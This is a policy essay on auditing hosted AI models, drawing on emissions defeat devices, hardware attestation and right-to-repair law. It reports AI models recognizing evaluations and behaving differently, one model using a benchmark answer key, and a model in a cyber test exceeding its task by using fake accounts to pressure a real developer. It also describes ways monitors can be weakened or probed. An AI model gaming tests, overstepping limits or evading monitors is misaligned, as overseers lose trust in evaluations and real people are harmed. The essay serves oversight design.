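An outsider can check for a substitute model by examining a service's answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method for services that run open-weight models, since the auditor can then run a trusted copy. Roughly, the auditor sends a prompt to the copy many times, scores the answers, and finds where the service's answer would rank among them. If the service runs the same model in the same way, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that bunch at one end over many prompts show that something differs. The test can detect a compressed version substituted for the original model.

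But the same model can also give different answers when its instructions or sampling settings change. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which looks at companies that resell access to models, warns that this shift can be large enough to cause a false accusation of swapping models. Honest providers differ in the instructions and settings they use.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for such differences by looking for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. The researchers collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services running two open models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every honest service. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 setups. Other tests that allowed for the same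 legitimate settings had no power to detect this substitution with 200 requests.

A few hundred requests cost little, so a regulator could run such tests often. But at a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, testing 26 honest services every month would produce about 22 false alarms a year. Repeating the test may not help much, because an honest service with unusual settings will probably still have them next time. Positive results are therefore better used to choose which providers to inspect than to justify fines.

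The auditor of a closed frontier model has no trusted copy of it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually see only a fixed user interface and can't control sampling or read internal logs. One solution would be to collect reference answers under supervision when the provider certifies the model, then compare later answers with them. A provider that recognized the auditor's prompts could still send them to the certified model.

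### Evidence signed by the hardware

Attestation doesn't require the auditor to guess from the answers. As Duddu and colleagues describe it, the method relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the operator's other software can't read or alter. It works like this:

1. The machine loads the program into the protected environment.
2. The hardware calculates a hash of the program and its starting state.
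3. The hardware signs a report containing that hash, using a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with the registered value.

The report proves that a genuine chip loaded the expected program. To show which model was running, that program must also hash the weights and include the hash in the signed evidence, as KNOX does. Several regulators can check the same report without having to trust the provider or each other.

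KNOX also puts a monitor inside the protected environment. Before an agent uses a tool, the monitor compares the action with a list of permitted actions and blocks it if it isn't listed. The signed record includes each action and the monitor's decision, so it shows which model ran and whether the monitor checked its actions. It doesn't show that the monitor's decisions were right, particularly since KNOX relies on another language model to judge whether an action complies with privacy law.

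Duddu and colleagues built their prototype on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip, and the attestations added less than 1% overhead. However, they used open-weight models and assumed that nobody would physically attack the machine. That assumption is a problem for a regulator because a provider with its own data center has physical access to every machine in it.

Ansari reviewed provider documents saved on May 22, 2026, and found that none of the main model APIs offered attested inference. Google and Amazon sold protected environments to customers who ran their own software, but didn't extend them to their model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock. Anthropic and OpenAI documented nothing similar. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology, and thinks providers could comply with a mandate in two to three years. Such decisions can change quickly, so a legislator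 should check the current documentation before relying on the May finding.

Anthropic and Google sign some of a model's reasoning, which lets their APIs confirm that the reasoning is genuine when a customer sends it back in a later request. Outsiders can't use the signature to check which model answered.

A stronger option is a zero-knowledge proof, which would show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. Researchers have done this for small models. Ansari reports that the extra time and computation needed for frontier models are orders of magnitude too high for commercial use, and estimates that the technology is five to ten years away. Ansari gives the same estimate for certificates that tie each answer to attested hardware.

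Until those certificates exist, a provider could attest one machine and answer most requests from a thousand others. An inspector could reduce that risk by picking live requests at random, asking which machines handled them, and demanding a fresh report from each, but would still rely on the provider to identify the machines. Once answers carry signatures, attestation should have its own coverage ratio, with all the answers the provider served as the denominator.

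## Finding manufacturers who game the interface

Signed records can show that a certified monitor ran on every request, but not whether the company designed the monitor to find anything or whether the product behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress, lists accusations since 1973 about defeat devices, which are design elements that make emission controls less effective in normal use. Honda's case concerned the diagnostic system itself, while in Volkswagen's the car detected the official test.

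### Honda's misfire monitor

An engine misfires when the fuel in a cylinder doesn't burn properly. Unburned fuel then enters the exhaust and can damage the catalyst, so OBD II has to detect misfires and warn the driver. According to the California Air Resources Board's *ARB Announces Settlement With Honda To Extend Emission Warranties*, Board staff tested Hondas on the road and found that the system detected misfires very late or not at all.

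The federal government then investigated nationally and alleged that Honda had disabled the misfire monitor on 1.6 million cars from model years 1995 to 1997 and had not reported this when applying for permission to sell them. The Justice Department's *American Honda Agrees to $267 Million Settlement* (1998) describes what was then the largest settlement under the Clean Air Act. Honda agreed to spend at least $250 million on longer warranties, engine checks and tune-ups, pay $12.6 million in civil penalties, and spend $4.5 million on environmental projects. EPA estimated that the misfiring cars would otherwise have emitted more than 8,000 tons of hydrocarbons.

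According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Decree*, Honda had told regulators that the monitor switched off below −9°C. The government alleged that there were other shutoffs that Honda had not adequately disclosed, and software that sometimes reset the counter of engine revolutions used in misfire detection. A misfire monitor counts misfires over a block of revolutions, so a reset can stop it from completing the block. If the block were 1,000 revolutions and the counter went back to zero after every 900, the monitor would never reach a result.

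Honda denied breaking the law, and the settlement did not decide whether it had. Honda (1998) blamed "differing legal interpretations" of the rule and said that the monitor paused under certain conditions to avoid false alarms about minor misfires. This is plausible, because misfires were so hard to detect that California had given carmakers some relief in 1993. California itself called the problem a "software flaw" in its announcement. But Honda could have listed every pause in its applications, as it did for cold weather, and regulators could then have disputed them before 1.6 million cars were on the road.

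An AI provider could weaken a monitor just as quietly. Suppose a monitor flags an account after five suspicious requests, but the count restarts whenever the user opens a new conversation. Someone who sends four such requests per conversation will never trigger it. The provider might have a decent reason for the restart, such as to avoid flagging biologists who ask many borderline questions over a month. The monitor's coverage would still be 100%, because it processed every session.

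Providers could also lower their counts by changing the categories. A provider might confirm 400 alarms for biological weapons in one quarter, then move general questions about pathogens into a new "sensitive science" category that the regulator doesn't track. The next quarter's count might be 150, even though neither the traffic nor the monitor has changed. The new category may even be better, if it keeps nursing students' questions out of the biological weapons count. A rule could require the provider to sort one stored sample of alarms under both the old and the new definitions and publish both counts, so that readers can tell how much of the drop came from relabeling.

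### How Volkswagen's cars told a test from a road

According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that fully activated the emission controls only during official tests. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

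In an official test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published speed profile. The main American city cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the profile is published, any laboratory can repeat the test, but the carmaker also knows exactly what a test looks like.

Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, worked out how the software used this information. They studied the engine computer's code and technical documents that had leaked to hobbyists who tune cars. The software worked roughly as follows:

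1. When the engine starts, the computer checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If they are within broad limits, which they usually are on the road too, it assumes that a test may be under way and uses the clean settings.
2. As the car moves, the computer compares the distance covered with the time elapsed. It holds up to ten pairs of curves, many of which closely follow the upper and lower limits of an official test cycle.
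3. Once the car has strayed outside every pair of curves, the computer rules out a test and switches to its road settings. It can also switch after a set time or number of engine revolutions.
4. The road settings can change the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas that the engine recirculates, among other things.

A car going 60 mph on a highway covers 11 miles in about 11 minutes, while the city test takes 31, so the car soon leaves the city curve. Some curves were loose enough to fit many kinds of driving, so software dated December 2014, when California was already investigating, applied a further check to three of them. If the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, the computer ruled out those cycles, because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

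The software only had to avoid mistaking a test for ordinary driving, because a car that made the opposite mistake would just run clean for a while. This makes cheating much easier than the long list of checks might suggest. General Motors used a single clue in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995, which was that the air conditioning was always off in official tests. When the driver turned it on, the engine ran on a richer mixture, which prevented stalling but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Contag and colleagues also found that a Fiat 500X cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often after 26 minutes and 40 seconds of running, about as long as a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, which could be literally true because a timer only measures how long the car has been running.

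The discovery came from outside the regulatory system. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had heard that European diesels passed their tests but polluted much more on the road. It hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in ordinary American driving, with portable equipment at the tailpipe. Some Volkswagens emitted far more than the standard allowed, while a BMW met it, which showed that the standard was achievable.

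Yacobucci notes that manufacturers' own tests of cars in use had missed the problem. EPA's laboratory checks, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year, had also missed it. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall. It admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015, after both regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

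There is no sign that the cars' own diagnostics helped. None of these accounts credits a warning light or a fault code, and Contag and colleagues don't examine the question. One would expect the diagnostics to report nothing, since OBD looks for parts that have stopped working and these parts were doing what the software told them to do. The diagnostics also ran on the same computer as the defeat device. A checksum would presumably have matched too, because the defeat device was in the software that Volkswagen itself supplied.

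Reading the code was more productive. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that looks for pairs of curves matching official test cycles. It successfully analyzed 924 versions of the engine software, averaging under two minutes each. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, and 333 of those had at least one active test profile. The program would have missed the Fiat because its software used no curves. They also found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had written the code for both companies, which then enabled it through their own settings.

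Inspectors could search an AI provider's ordinary software in a similar way. The routing rules, filter settings and account lists are readable code, and any instruction to treat certain customers differently would have to be in them. Outside suppliers may provide many of the parts, as Bosch did, so inspectors need the settings as well as the code. They couldn't search a neural network's weights this way, because the weights contain no such readable instruction.

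### Faked inspections and special versions

The person using the scan tool can cheat too. In January 2010, federal prosecutors announced indictments against ten Las Vegas emissions testers for "clean scanning". A tester would enter the identification number of a car that would fail, then plug the scan tool into one that would pass. According to the indictments, customers paid an extra $10 to $100. Newer cars send their identification number through the port, so the inspection computer can compare it with the one the tester typed.

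Clean scanning, in which an emissions inspector tests a clean car in place of the one that was brought in, would be even easier with AI because there is no physical car to check. An auditor paid by the developer could read the signals of a well-monitored model and file them under another model's name, or submit last month's readings again. To prevent old readings from being reused, the regulator could send a new random number for the interface to include in each signed reading. Attestation would still have to show which model produced the reading.

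A company can serve evaluators a special version without the help of a dishonest auditor, and AI companies have already done something close to this on public leaderboards. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised its high score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people could not download. The experimental version ranked second, while the released version came in around 32nd when the operators added it. As in Honda's case, the argument was over how to interpret the rules. Meta's announcement had described the tested version as experimental, but the operators said that Meta's interpretation of their policy was not what they expected from providers, and they tightened the rules.

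Shivalika Singh and colleagues later reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the same site before the release. Choosing the best of many attempts raises the score even if none is better than the others. If the scores of 27 equally good versions differed only by chance, the highest would be expected to be about two standard deviations above the average.

These cases concern popularity, and no comparable case involving a safety regulator appears to be public. The technique would be simple, though, because an AI provider can recognize an evaluator by the account that sends the request. Volkswagen had to infer a test from the car's movements.

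A special version can also be legitimate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with the usual cyber safeguards turned off, which is a sensible way to find out what a model can do. The rule should therefore require every evaluation to be labeled with any differences between the tested system and the one customers get, and treat an undisclosed difference as a violation.

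### When the model recognizes the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to decide to cheat, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone asking it to, because its training data and general skill at reading a situation give it plenty of clues. Test recognition means a model judges, correctly or not, that it is probably being evaluated.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose measuring the effect on behavior rather than asking what the model "knows". Let P_T be how often a behavior occurs in test-like settings and P_D how often it occurs when the same tasks look like ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

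ED = P_T − P_D.

In their worked example, a model schemes (acts covertly against what its users want) in 5% of tests, and the safety limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, ED = −0.20 and P_D = 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25. The model appears to pass, but its real rate is two and a half times the limit.

They also prove that an average score can't reveal the differential. Suppose one model follows a rule in every test and never in ordinary use, while another follows it half the time in both. Both models score 50% over an equal mix of the two settings, but the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Running more of the same mix wouldn't distinguish them. A normal benchmark is even less informative because it samples only the test setting.

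The proof shows that a gap could go unnoticed, and several documented cases make one likely. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, while answering difficult web-research questions, guessed that they came from the BrowseComp benchmark, then found the answer key and used it. Separately, Anthropic translated a model's activations into text and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, 16% of a test for destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to take part.

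A model may recognize a test without changing its behavior. The best evidence that recognition can change behavior comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming. Covert behavior increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. As Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, a test with that reasoning removed still differs from real use, so the size of the gap between behavior in tests and in real use remains unknown.

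Newer models seem to think about tests more. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

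The 96% is hard to interpret without the same figure for ordinary use. If the model has this thought in 96% of tests and 1% of real conversations, it can tell the two apart almost perfectly. If the rate is 96% in both, the thought doesn't help distinguish tests from real conversations, and a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would behave well nearly all the time. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it.

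Anthropic's own measure comes closer to capturing the effect on behavior. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the extent to which awareness of a test is linked to a concrete choice. The score was high enough to indicate such a link in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way the choices changed or by how much. The objection is fair, because a regulator can't correct a test score without knowing whether awareness raised or lowered it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

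A model can also mistake reality for a test. In the AISI cyber evaluation, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the task and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

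In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so a mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the attacks. Newer models behaved better, and according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. An outside inspector with only a summary score would have little chance of settling that question, since two organizations with much more access disagree about it.

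When a diagnostic interface relies on test attacks, a monitor's certified error rate may come from prompts that the model recognizes as tests. The model's activations on those prompts may differ from those during a real attack, so the error rate may not apply to real use. The interface could include a probe for test recognition so that evaluators know which results to distrust. This would help for a while, but if developers trained the model until the probe stopped firing, the model might still recognize tests in a way the probe didn't detect.

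### What could expose gaming

No single check covers all of these cases:

| Check | Weakened monitor | Special version for evaluators | Model that recognizes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts | Yes | Yes | Only if the test resembles real use |
| Comparison with independent records | Yes, for harms that someone records | Yes, for the same harms | Yes, for the same harms |
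| Disclosure of auxiliary software | Yes, if the company is honest | Yes, if the company is honest | No, since nobody wrote any |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Only if staff have noticed |

Testing a model unannounced is like measuring a car's emissions on the road. Kirill Levchenko, a researcher on the firmware study, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it would screen for defeat devices and might require additional tests.

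For AI, a regulator could open paid accounts through ordinary businesses and send the same attacks from those accounts and from its official one. Suppose the monitor stops 90% of attacks from the official account and 80% from the others. With 100 attacks in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.05,

so the gap of 10 points is only two standard errors, which chance would produce about one time in 20. With 400 independent attacks in each group, it is four standard errors, and chance is no longer a reasonable explanation. This is cheap enough to repeat every few months.

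Ordinary accounts conceal who is asking, but the prompt itself can still reveal that it is a test, as the speed profile did for Volkswagen. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE to address this. The auditor builds two versions of a task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and asks people to guess which is which. The same model then runs both versions. The auditor removes suspected clues, such as a tidy benchmark format, one at a time to see which ones change the model's behavior.

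The result is a narrower claim, for example that the model stayed under the limit in test-like conditions only. The paper applies TRACE to published incidents but runs no new experiments, so nobody yet knows how well it works. A model may also pick up clues that people miss. Some tasks, such as contrived scenarios written to provoke deception, have no realistic everyday version.

Covert testing has practical problems as well. The provider may close the accounts for sending dangerous requests, which would be a good sign about its safeguards but would end the test. Regulators would need legal protection for breaking the terms of service, and somewhere secure to keep any dangerous answers they received. Testing agents requires even more care. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests, and a regulator shouldn't make a test more realistic by letting an agent act on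 people outside it.

Volkswagen was exposed by a measurement it didn't control. The closest equivalent for AI would be records held by someone other than the provider. If a customer's backup system shows that an agent wrongly deleted files 40 times in a month, and the provider's interface raised alarms about six of those deletions, the monitor caught 15%. A provider that had certified 80% would have to explain the gap. This check works for frequent, visible failures in systems that someone already logs, but it works poorly for weapons advice, where the harm may come years later or never and nobody can measure it independently.

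Disclosure is a weaker check against a determined cheat, but it would probably have prevented much of the Honda dispute. The consent decree defines an auxiliary emission control device as any design element that senses something like temperature or engine speed to activate, change, delay or deactivate part of the emission controls. An equivalent definition for AI could cover any rule or component that changes when a monitor runs, how sensitive it is, what it reports, or which model answers. Providers would list all of these, including the harmless ones, and give a reason for each. The list would include the restarting counter and any special treatment of evaluators' accounts.

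Volkswagen hid its software despite a duty to disclose it, so a list can't be the only safeguard. Against such a company, the list is mainly useful after an investigator finds an unlisted switch in the code. The investigator then has to prove only that the switch was there and not on the list, not how much harm it did.

Company staff can report things that no outside test would find. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement, an employee told California regulators about the cheating in August 2015, against his superiors' instructions. By then road measurements had made the company's official story hard to maintain, so the two sources of evidence probably reinforced each other. California's SB 53 already protects certain employees of large AI developers who report serious risks. Employees can report that somebody raised a threshold before an audit, but they can't report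 a habit the model picked up in training if nobody at the company has noticed it.

Euro 7, Europe's newest emission standard, is meant to put an outcome measurement inside the vehicle. Its on-board monitoring system has to detect when exhaust emissions exceed the limits, store a record and send the data off the vehicle. It is far too early for results from the road. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, the standard applies to new types of cars and vans from November 29, 2026, and to all new cars and vans a year later. It applies to new types of heavy trucks and buses from May 2028 and to all new ones from May 2029.

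The change in what the car checks is still a useful example for AI. OBD checks whether a part has failed. On-board monitoring measures whether the car emits too much pollution, which would include pollution from an engine that has no failed parts but was programmed to cheat. The AI equivalent would score the answers and actions that reach users after all routing and filtering, whether or not a safeguard had flagged them. A carmaker can still program its emission sensor to read low, and an AI provider could do the same with its output monitor, so inspectors would have to keep checking both against their own measurements.

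## Deciding who may read which signals

Outsiders can check a provider's signals only if they can read them. For cars, Congress decided in 1990 that anyone may read the emission diagnostics, and carmakers and repair shops have argued ever since about how far that access should extend. An AI rule could not simply copy the decision, because some AI signals contain people's conversations and others would help people evade the monitors.

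### What the Clean Air Act opened

The U.S. Code sets three conditions for a car's diagnostic port in 42 U.S.C. 7521(m)(4), and GM's old ALDL link would not have met all of them. The connectors must be the same on all vehicles. Access must be "unrestricted", so a maker can't demand a code or a device that only it supplies. The data must be usable without special decoding information.

Someone who reads the code P0420 still has to know how to fix the car, so paragraph (5) requires makers to give anyone who repairs vehicles the information needed to use the diagnostics and make emission-related repairs. Makers can withhold trade secrets, but not if they have given the same information to their franchised dealers, even indirectly. EPA therefore doesn't have to decide whether a wiring diagram is a secret if the maker has already sent it to its dealers.

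EPA's first rule on this, in 1995, let makers list their repair documents on a shared website with prices. They could either sell their own diagnostic tool or give tool companies the data to build one. EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From Motor Vehicles and New Motor Vehicle Engines* (2003) required them to sell the tool and share the data. They also had to post the full text of the documents online within six months of a model's introduction and keep it there for at least 15 years. For each monitor, makers had to describe what it measures, under what conditions and how often it runs, its typical fault threshold and the codes it can store.

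EPA cited industry estimates that independent mechanics do up to 80% of all repairs, including most of the work on older cars, which tend to pollute more. Carmakers had said that their own dealers had too few service bays for all the cars on the road. But the rule let carmakers charge for access and withhold the information they use to design and manufacture parts.

Carmakers also didn't have to put anti-theft information online, as long as they offered another way to get it. An industry body, the National Automotive Service Task Force, now keeps a registry of locksmiths and technicians who may obtain key codes. So even the open system for cars limits one kind of data to people who have passed a background check.

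Publishing a catalyst monitor's threshold does no harm because doing so doesn't change how a worn catalyst behaves, but a person looking for weapons advice could use an AI monitor's threshold to avoid detection.

### The argument over remote data

The Clean Air Act covers only emissions. Massachusetts voters approved a broader repair law in 2012, and the legislature merged it with its own version in 2013. According to SEMA News' *U.S. House Committee Advances Legislation to Enact Right-to-Repair Provisions*, carmakers accepted similar terms nationwide in 2014. They agreed to give independent shops the same diagnostic and repair information as dealers, through a standard, non-proprietary interface from model year 2018.

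That settlement largely left out telematics, the cellular link through which most new cars now send fault codes and other data to their makers. In 2020, a second Massachusetts ballot measure tried to include it by requiring any car that uses telematics to have an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform" (quoted by the law firm Nelson Mullins). The platform must give owners their car's mechanical data through a mobile app, and repair shops can have the data too if the owner agrees.

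The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued the same month. In June 2023 the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told carmakers not to comply, because hackers could use open remote access to interfere with steering or braking in many cars at once. Two months later the agency said that a short-range link such as Bluetooth could be acceptable. A federal judge rejected the carmakers' challenge in February 2025. Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell* (2025) reports that the decision rested on a narrow reading of the law and the lack of a clear conflict with federal rules.

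The carmakers appealed. At the argument in February 2026, one judge said parts of the law "troubled" her, and the court urged both sides to seek mediation (Bigelow, 2026, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*). The state's attorney general rejected the idea of a compromise, and the court had still not ruled by late August, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026).

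Two side effects are more useful to someone drafting an AI rule than the case itself. Subaru and Kia responded to the 2020 law by switching off telematics in new cars sold in Massachusetts, because the duty to share data applied only to cars that used it. An AI rule that required access to monitors only where a provider chose to run them would create the same incentive to switch them off, so a duty to share a signal has to come with a duty to produce it. In Maine, a similar law assigned the access platform to an independent entity, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued because no such entity existed when the duty began.

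### The case for each side

*Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) makes the independents' case. In its survey, 88% of mechanics had turned away a repair in the past year because they couldn't get or afford the software. The paper also estimates that software delays waste $12 billion of mechanics' time a year. All three authors work for repair-advocacy groups, and the $12 billion is a rough extrapolation from what mechanics remember about their own delays.

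They are more persuasive about who hears of a fault first. A Lexus owner's phone shows an oil warning and a button for booking a dealer. The maker has the data behind the warning, but the owner can't pass that data on to another mechanic. Keeping data with the maker doesn't keep it private, either. Wiens and colleagues retell the case of a reporter whose family's Chevrolet app said they weren't enrolled in GM's driving-monitoring program. Her husband then requested his file from the data broker LexisNexis and found details of 203 of their trips.

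Carmakers base their case on security, and researchers have given them good evidence. In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues connected a laptop to the diagnostic port of an ordinary car and showed that they could disable the brakes and stop the engine. A year later Stephen Checkoway and colleagues attacked a "pass-through" device, a type of tool that EPA's 2003 rule had promoted so that independent repair shops could reprogram cars. They took over the device through the shop's Wi-Fi and used it to install malicious code on connected cars. In 2015 Ian Foster and colleagues controlled a Corvette's brakes by sending text messages to a small tracking device plugged into its diagnostic port.

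All three attacks depended on sending commands into the car. Reading fault codes wouldn't have been enough, although the same connector carries both. The attacks are therefore a strong reason to separate permission to read from permission to send commands, but they give little reason to stop a mechanic from finding out why a warning light is on.

Some carmakers put a security gateway between the diagnostic port and the rest of the car. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on one in October 2023, in case C-296/22. Two repair chains, A.T.U. and Carglass, had sued FCA Italy, which makes Fiats. To do jobs such as clearing fault codes, an independent workshop had to register with FCA, log in, pay for a subscription and connect its tool to a server that FCA had chosen. FCA defended this as protection against hackers. Makers still have to secure their cars, but the Court held that they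 can't do it by placing conditions on access that the EU's vehicle-approval regulation doesn't contain.

Congress has not gone that far. According to the House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade (2026), the original REPAIR Act would have banned technological or legal barriers between owners and the data their vehicles generate. In May 2026 the full committee replaced it with a narrower text. According to CollisionWeek's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Codifies Industry MOUs in Place of Full* (2026), the new version would turn the 2014 agreement and a similar one for trucks into law, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, but would omit the telematics requirement. The bill's sponsor, Neal Dunn, objected that this "fails to protect consumers".

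Supporters want the text to pass as part of a large highway bill. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bill was still not law in mid-November, though the likely next chair of the House transportation committee has said he won't start from scratch. Current highway funding runs out on December 11, according to *Trump backs the freedom to fix. Now Congress must act* (Stratmann, 2026). If the narrower text passes, federal law will require what carmakers accepted twelve years ago, and the argument over remote data will continue.

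A hosted AI model's data can only be read remotely. Its interface should therefore be read-only from the start, so that nobody can use it to change a threshold, clear a code or switch off a monitor. That would remove the kind of danger that Koscher and colleagues demonstrated, but reading AI signals has its own risks.

### What the signals would give away

The first risk is to users' privacy. People ask AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and sharing the activations instead of the text wouldn't protect them. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues exactly reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages from their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to summarize a text. A frontier model's activations contain far more numbers, so a regulator should treat them as a copy of the conversation.

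A flag can hurt someone even if the conversation is never disclosed. If the nursing student's university received a list of students whose conversations had set off the first check for biological weapons, nearly everyone on it would be innocent, because harmful conversations are so rare.

The second risk is evasion. Users can always tell when a filter blocks their request, but a score gives them more information. Suppose the alarm trips at 0.86, and someone rewords a blocked request and is blocked again. Without the score, they can't tell whether the rewording helped, but if the interface shows that the score fell from 0.97 to 0.90, they know they are getting closer and can use software to repeat the process thousands of times. Some alarms only send the conversation to a reviewer, without blocking anything. If users could see these alarms immediately, a careful attacker would know exactly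 when to stop.

Third, competitors could use the signals to copy models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Ordinary answers are enough for that, but a diagnostic interface could make the problem worse by exposing the model's full reasoning.

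But the reasoning is also valuable for oversight. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in which monitors caught 52% of bad behavior on average without the agent's reasoning and 80% with it. So auditors should be able to read the reasoning, but not through a port that is open to everyone.

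Small technical fields can also reveal trade secrets. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used information about token probabilities from OpenAI's public API to work out the entire last layer of two of its older models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. If a drafter lists token probabilities as a harmless diagnostic, the standard could reintroduce the weakness.

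Companies will also claim secrecy for information that is merely embarrassing, such as a monitor's miss rate. The Clean Air Act's dealer test would help. If a provider shows its probe scores to one paying partner or one friendly auditor, it shouldn't be able to call them a trade secret when another accredited auditor asks. The test can't apply across all kinds of reader, though, because a score that is safe to give an auditor may not be safe to publish.

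### What counting and waiting can protect

Totals are much safer than individual records if the groups are large enough. Suppose a provider published hourly alarm counts for each category and language, and one count averaged two. Someone could send 20 test attacks, see that count rise to 19 and conclude that the monitor had caught about 17. If the provider published only a quarterly total of around 10,000, those 17 alarms would be undetectable, because random variation would move the total by about √10,000 = 100.

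Small counts can also identify people. Suppose three clinics use the same medical chatbot and the provider hides any count below 10. The provider reports 41 alarms for all three, 18 for the first and 20 for the second. Anyone can subtract to find that the third clinic had three, and if only one doctor works there, the count is about her.

Adding random noise is a better defense. In a standard method called differential privacy, the provider publishes

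published count = true count + Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε,

where Δ is the most that one person can add to the count and ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more. If the provider counts at most five alarms per person and sets ε to 0.5, the scale is 10 and the typical error is √2 × 10 ≈ 14. On a total of 10,000, that hardly matters. On the third clinic's count of three, it hides the doctor almost completely.

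The protection from the noise weakens with each release, so four quarterly reports that include the same person have a combined ε of 2. The cap of five also means that somebody who sets off 200 alarms is counted the same as somebody who sets off five. That is probably acceptable for the public but not for a regulator, who should get exact, uncapped counts in confidence.

Whether a signal should be delayed depends on its use. An alarm about an agent that has started deleting the wrong files is useless a week later. Delaying a silent misuse alarm by a week means an attacker has to wait a week, rather than a few seconds, to learn from each attempt. But delaying the release of a monitor's technical details protects it only if the provider changes the monitor in the meantime. If the same probe is still running after 90 days, its thresholds are as useful to an attacker as they were on the first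 day. It would therefore make more sense to release technical details when a version is retired than after a fixed period.

### Who gets what

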